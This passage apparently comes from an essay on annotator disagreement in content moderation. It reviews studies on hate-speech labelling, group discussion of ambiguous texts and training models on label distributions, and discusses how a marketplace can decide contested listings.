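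An owner may have good reason to keep a rule loose. It can then cover products that nobody foresaw, and people who disagree about the details may find it easier to support. The first reason is stronger, provided that somebody with authority decides the new cases. Dong and colleagues tested the second on statements from two large public discussions and found no sign that more ambiguous statements won broader support.

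### Where people disagree

Patterns in human disagreement can help a policy's owner find the part that needs attention. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, the workers disagreed on 950 posts, and 405 of those disagreements (42.6%) were only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

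Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration at the boundary between hate and offence. The concentration is fairly mild, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about 33% there. Their statistical test shows that disagreement was more common on posts whose majority label was "offensive" (68%) than on those labelled "hate speech" (51%) or "normal" (36%), but it doesn't address the spread across pairs.

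A platform that removes both hate speech and offensive posts would take down the posts in the 405 disputes whichever label they received. The other 545 disputes matter more to such a platform, because at least one worker considered each of those posts normal. If a platform removes only hate speech, the label determines whether a post in the 405 disputes stays up.

The workers also highlighted the words that had led to their labels. In 58% of the pairs that disagreed about whether one of the 405 posts was hateful or merely offensive, the words that both workers highlighted made up more than half of all the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Most of these workers therefore probably hadn't missed a slur that the other noticed, so a debate that points out overlooked details wouldn't help them much. They seem to differ over how bad a post must be to count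 as hate, although with only three workers per post, some of the splits could be mistakes.

Asking annotators about their disagreements gives more direct evidence. For *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had three annotators answer detailed questions about what Reddit comments imply. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments that all three considered toxic by implication, and sorted the disagreements by cause. The table shows two of the questions: what kind of claim a comment makes (about a situation, a quality or a behaviour), and whether the claim is positive, neutral or negative.

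| | Kind of claim | Positive, neutral or negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same answer from all three | 38% | 55% |
| Error | 11% | 21% |
| Compatible answers | 23% | 0% |
| Subjective difference | 15% | 4% |
| Unresolved, or several causes | 13% | 19% |

Annotators can give different but compatible answers when a comment implies more than one thing. One comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was God's punishment and also criticised the president for abandoning secularism. One annotator recorded the harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded the president's behaviour. Neither was wrong, so a debate between them would have been pointless.

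The causes were different when the answers were mutually exclusive. Nearly half of the disagreements about whether a claim was positive, neutral or negative were errors. A choice between "violates" and "allowed" is more like that question, so an operator should check for errors before concluding that its reviewers have different values. The exact proportions are uncertain because the sample is small and the annotators were classifying their own disagreements. Schouten and colleagues also left out comments where the annotators disagreed about whether there was any toxic implication, and these may be the hardest ones.

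### What people could settle by discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers discuss ambiguous texts and let them conclude that a case had no answer. In one task, they decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the other, they had a written definition and decided whether a sentence expressed a relation between a person and a place, such as having lived there.

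The 316 workers first labelled texts alone. The program then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and they discussed the text by chat in two sessions. Afterwards, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if all the group's members chose the same label.

Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed the disagreement on subjectivity, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement were almost 90% lower if everyone in the group called the case subjective than if nobody did. The odds were about three quarters lower for a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because their group had just failed to agree.

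The workers' comments fit the same pattern. Some who reached agreement said that they had gone back to the definition, or that others had pointed out something they had overlooked. One worker explained a failure to agree by writing, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm."

Missing context didn't make agreement detectably less likely, and when groups that blamed it did agree, they were more likely to choose the correct label. This is probably because workers had instructions not to infer anything that the sentence left out. Once a group noticed that a sentence left out where somebody had lived, it knew which label to choose. A marketplace that limits blade length could add a similar rule, such as rejecting any listing that doesn't state the length, so that its judges could agree on a label without guessing the length.

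Discussion also improved accuracy on 25 sentences with known answers. Workers who only reconsidered their labels, or who saw the others' labels but couldn't discuss them, showed no detectable improvement. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o, by contrast, gained as much from just reconsidering as from a full exchange of reasons. The evidence about people isn't strong, though, because the two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 workers, and the scores excluded every answer of "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

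The workers were also less inclined than models to follow a majority. Of the groups that began two to one, about half adopted the majority's label, and the rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's. In Shu's panel of models, 95% of verdicts were unanimous after one exchange. Schaekermann and colleagues designed their procedure to reduce the pressure to agree by hiding each worker's final choice from the others and accepting "irresolvable" as an answer. Designers of debates among models could copy both features.

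### Alternatives to a single label

When reviewers disagree, the marketplace can keep the distribution of their labels instead of choosing one. If six of ten reviewers allow the letter opener and four don't, it can record 60% "allowed" and 40% "violates".

Models can learn to predict such distributions. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters to match their confidence in a label to the share of people who chose it. If three of five annotators call a post offensive and the model answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9, the gap between its confidence and the annotators' share of 0.6 is 0.3.

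The model first learns from examples that contain a label, a reason and a confidence. The labels count for more when the annotators agreed, and the reasons, which mention why people might disagree, count for more when they didn't. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good reasons and a small gap. Each cell below gives Qwen3's accuracy against the majority label, then its average gap.

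| Training | Sarcasm | Sentiment | Offensiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority labels | 84.4% / 0.22 | 82.6% / 0.25 | 81.7% / 0.20 |
| Majority labels and reinforcement learning | 84.6% / 0.22 | 83.2% / 0.25 | 83.1% / 0.20 |
| Labels, reasons and confidence | 84.0% / 0.16 | 82.4% / 0.16 | 80.4% / 0.17 |
| Full method | 85.6% / 0.15 | 83.8% / 0.15 | 83.6% / 0.16 |

Training on human disagreement made the models' confidence much more realistic without lowering accuracy. Accuracy was higher than in the second row by a point or less, which is about seven texts in the sarcasm test. Including reasons and confidence in the examples narrowed the gap most, so an operator could get much of the benefit without the more complicated method.

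The operator would still need several human labels for each training case, preferably made under its own policy. When Lu and colleagues trained the model on sentiment and tested it on sarcasm, the gap was 0.30, twice as large as when they trained it on sarcasm.

In a similar experiment, Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the distribution of the HateXplain workers' labels. It matched the majority on 57.7% of the disputed posts, compared with 57.9% when they trained it on majority labels alone. They present this as a failure, but when three workers split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so 58% is not far below one worker's expected score. No training method can make a divided majority much easier to predict. Training on the distribution did make the model less confident in its mistakes about hate and offence.

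Keeping the distribution makes most sense when people differ in their values, rather than when they have made slips or lack a fact.

A judge could also answer "undecided". The operator then has to report how often this happens, because a judge that decides only the easiest listings can be very accurate but almost useless. It also helps to find out why the judge is undecided. Asking separately whether the policy permits a listing and whether it prohibits it can show that the policy doesn't address the listing.

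Sending disputed cases to a person works only if there aren't too many of them. If a panel disagrees on 3% of 10,000 listings a day, people have 300 to review. With a rule as divisive as the one about equality, they would have 9,400. The reviewer also needs the authority to say what the rule means, since otherwise the review only adds another opinion. If the marketplace stores each ruling with the reason and shows it to later judges, the next bayonet letter opener should get the same label. Courts use precedent this way, and He and colleagues note that the training methods they examined have no comparable safeguard.

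When the same dispute keeps recurring, amending the rule takes less work than deciding every case separately. The owner should test the new wording on listings it has labelled itself. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the choice between hate and offence with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5. This might reduce disagreement between annotators, but the platform would still have to decide what score is high enough to remove a post.

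### When a post must stay up or come down

Moderators can reply that they have to either remove a listing or leave it up, even when reviewers disagree. Labelling the letter opener "undecided" doesn't avoid that choice, because buyers either can or can't see it while the marketplace waits for a person's decision. Sellers can also reasonably expect identical items to be treated the same. Applying one debatable reading to everybody may be fairer than using labels that vary as much as reviewers' opinions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

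This is a good argument for taking one action, but the marketplace can do that and still keep the distribution. The distribution may even change which action is best. Suppose the reviewers are unsure whether the blade is sharp enough to break the rule, and 40% think it is. If leaving up a forbidden blade does four times as much harm as removing a permitted one, the expected harm is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from leaving the listing up and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from removing it. The marketplace should therefore remove the listing, even though most reviewers would allow it.

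That calculation treats 40% as the probability that the listing breaks the rule, which is reasonable when the doubt is about a fact. If the reviewers disagree about what "weapon" means, 40% is only the level of support for one reading. The owner then has to choose a reading and should tell the seller which one, so that the seller can challenge it.

A verdict is also much less necessary when nobody is waiting for one. A developer who trains a guardrail or scores a model can keep all the human labels for contested cases, or omit those cases and report how many there were. Reducing each case's labels to one discards information the developer has already paid for, and can train the guardrail to give confident answers on cases where careful reviewers disagreed.
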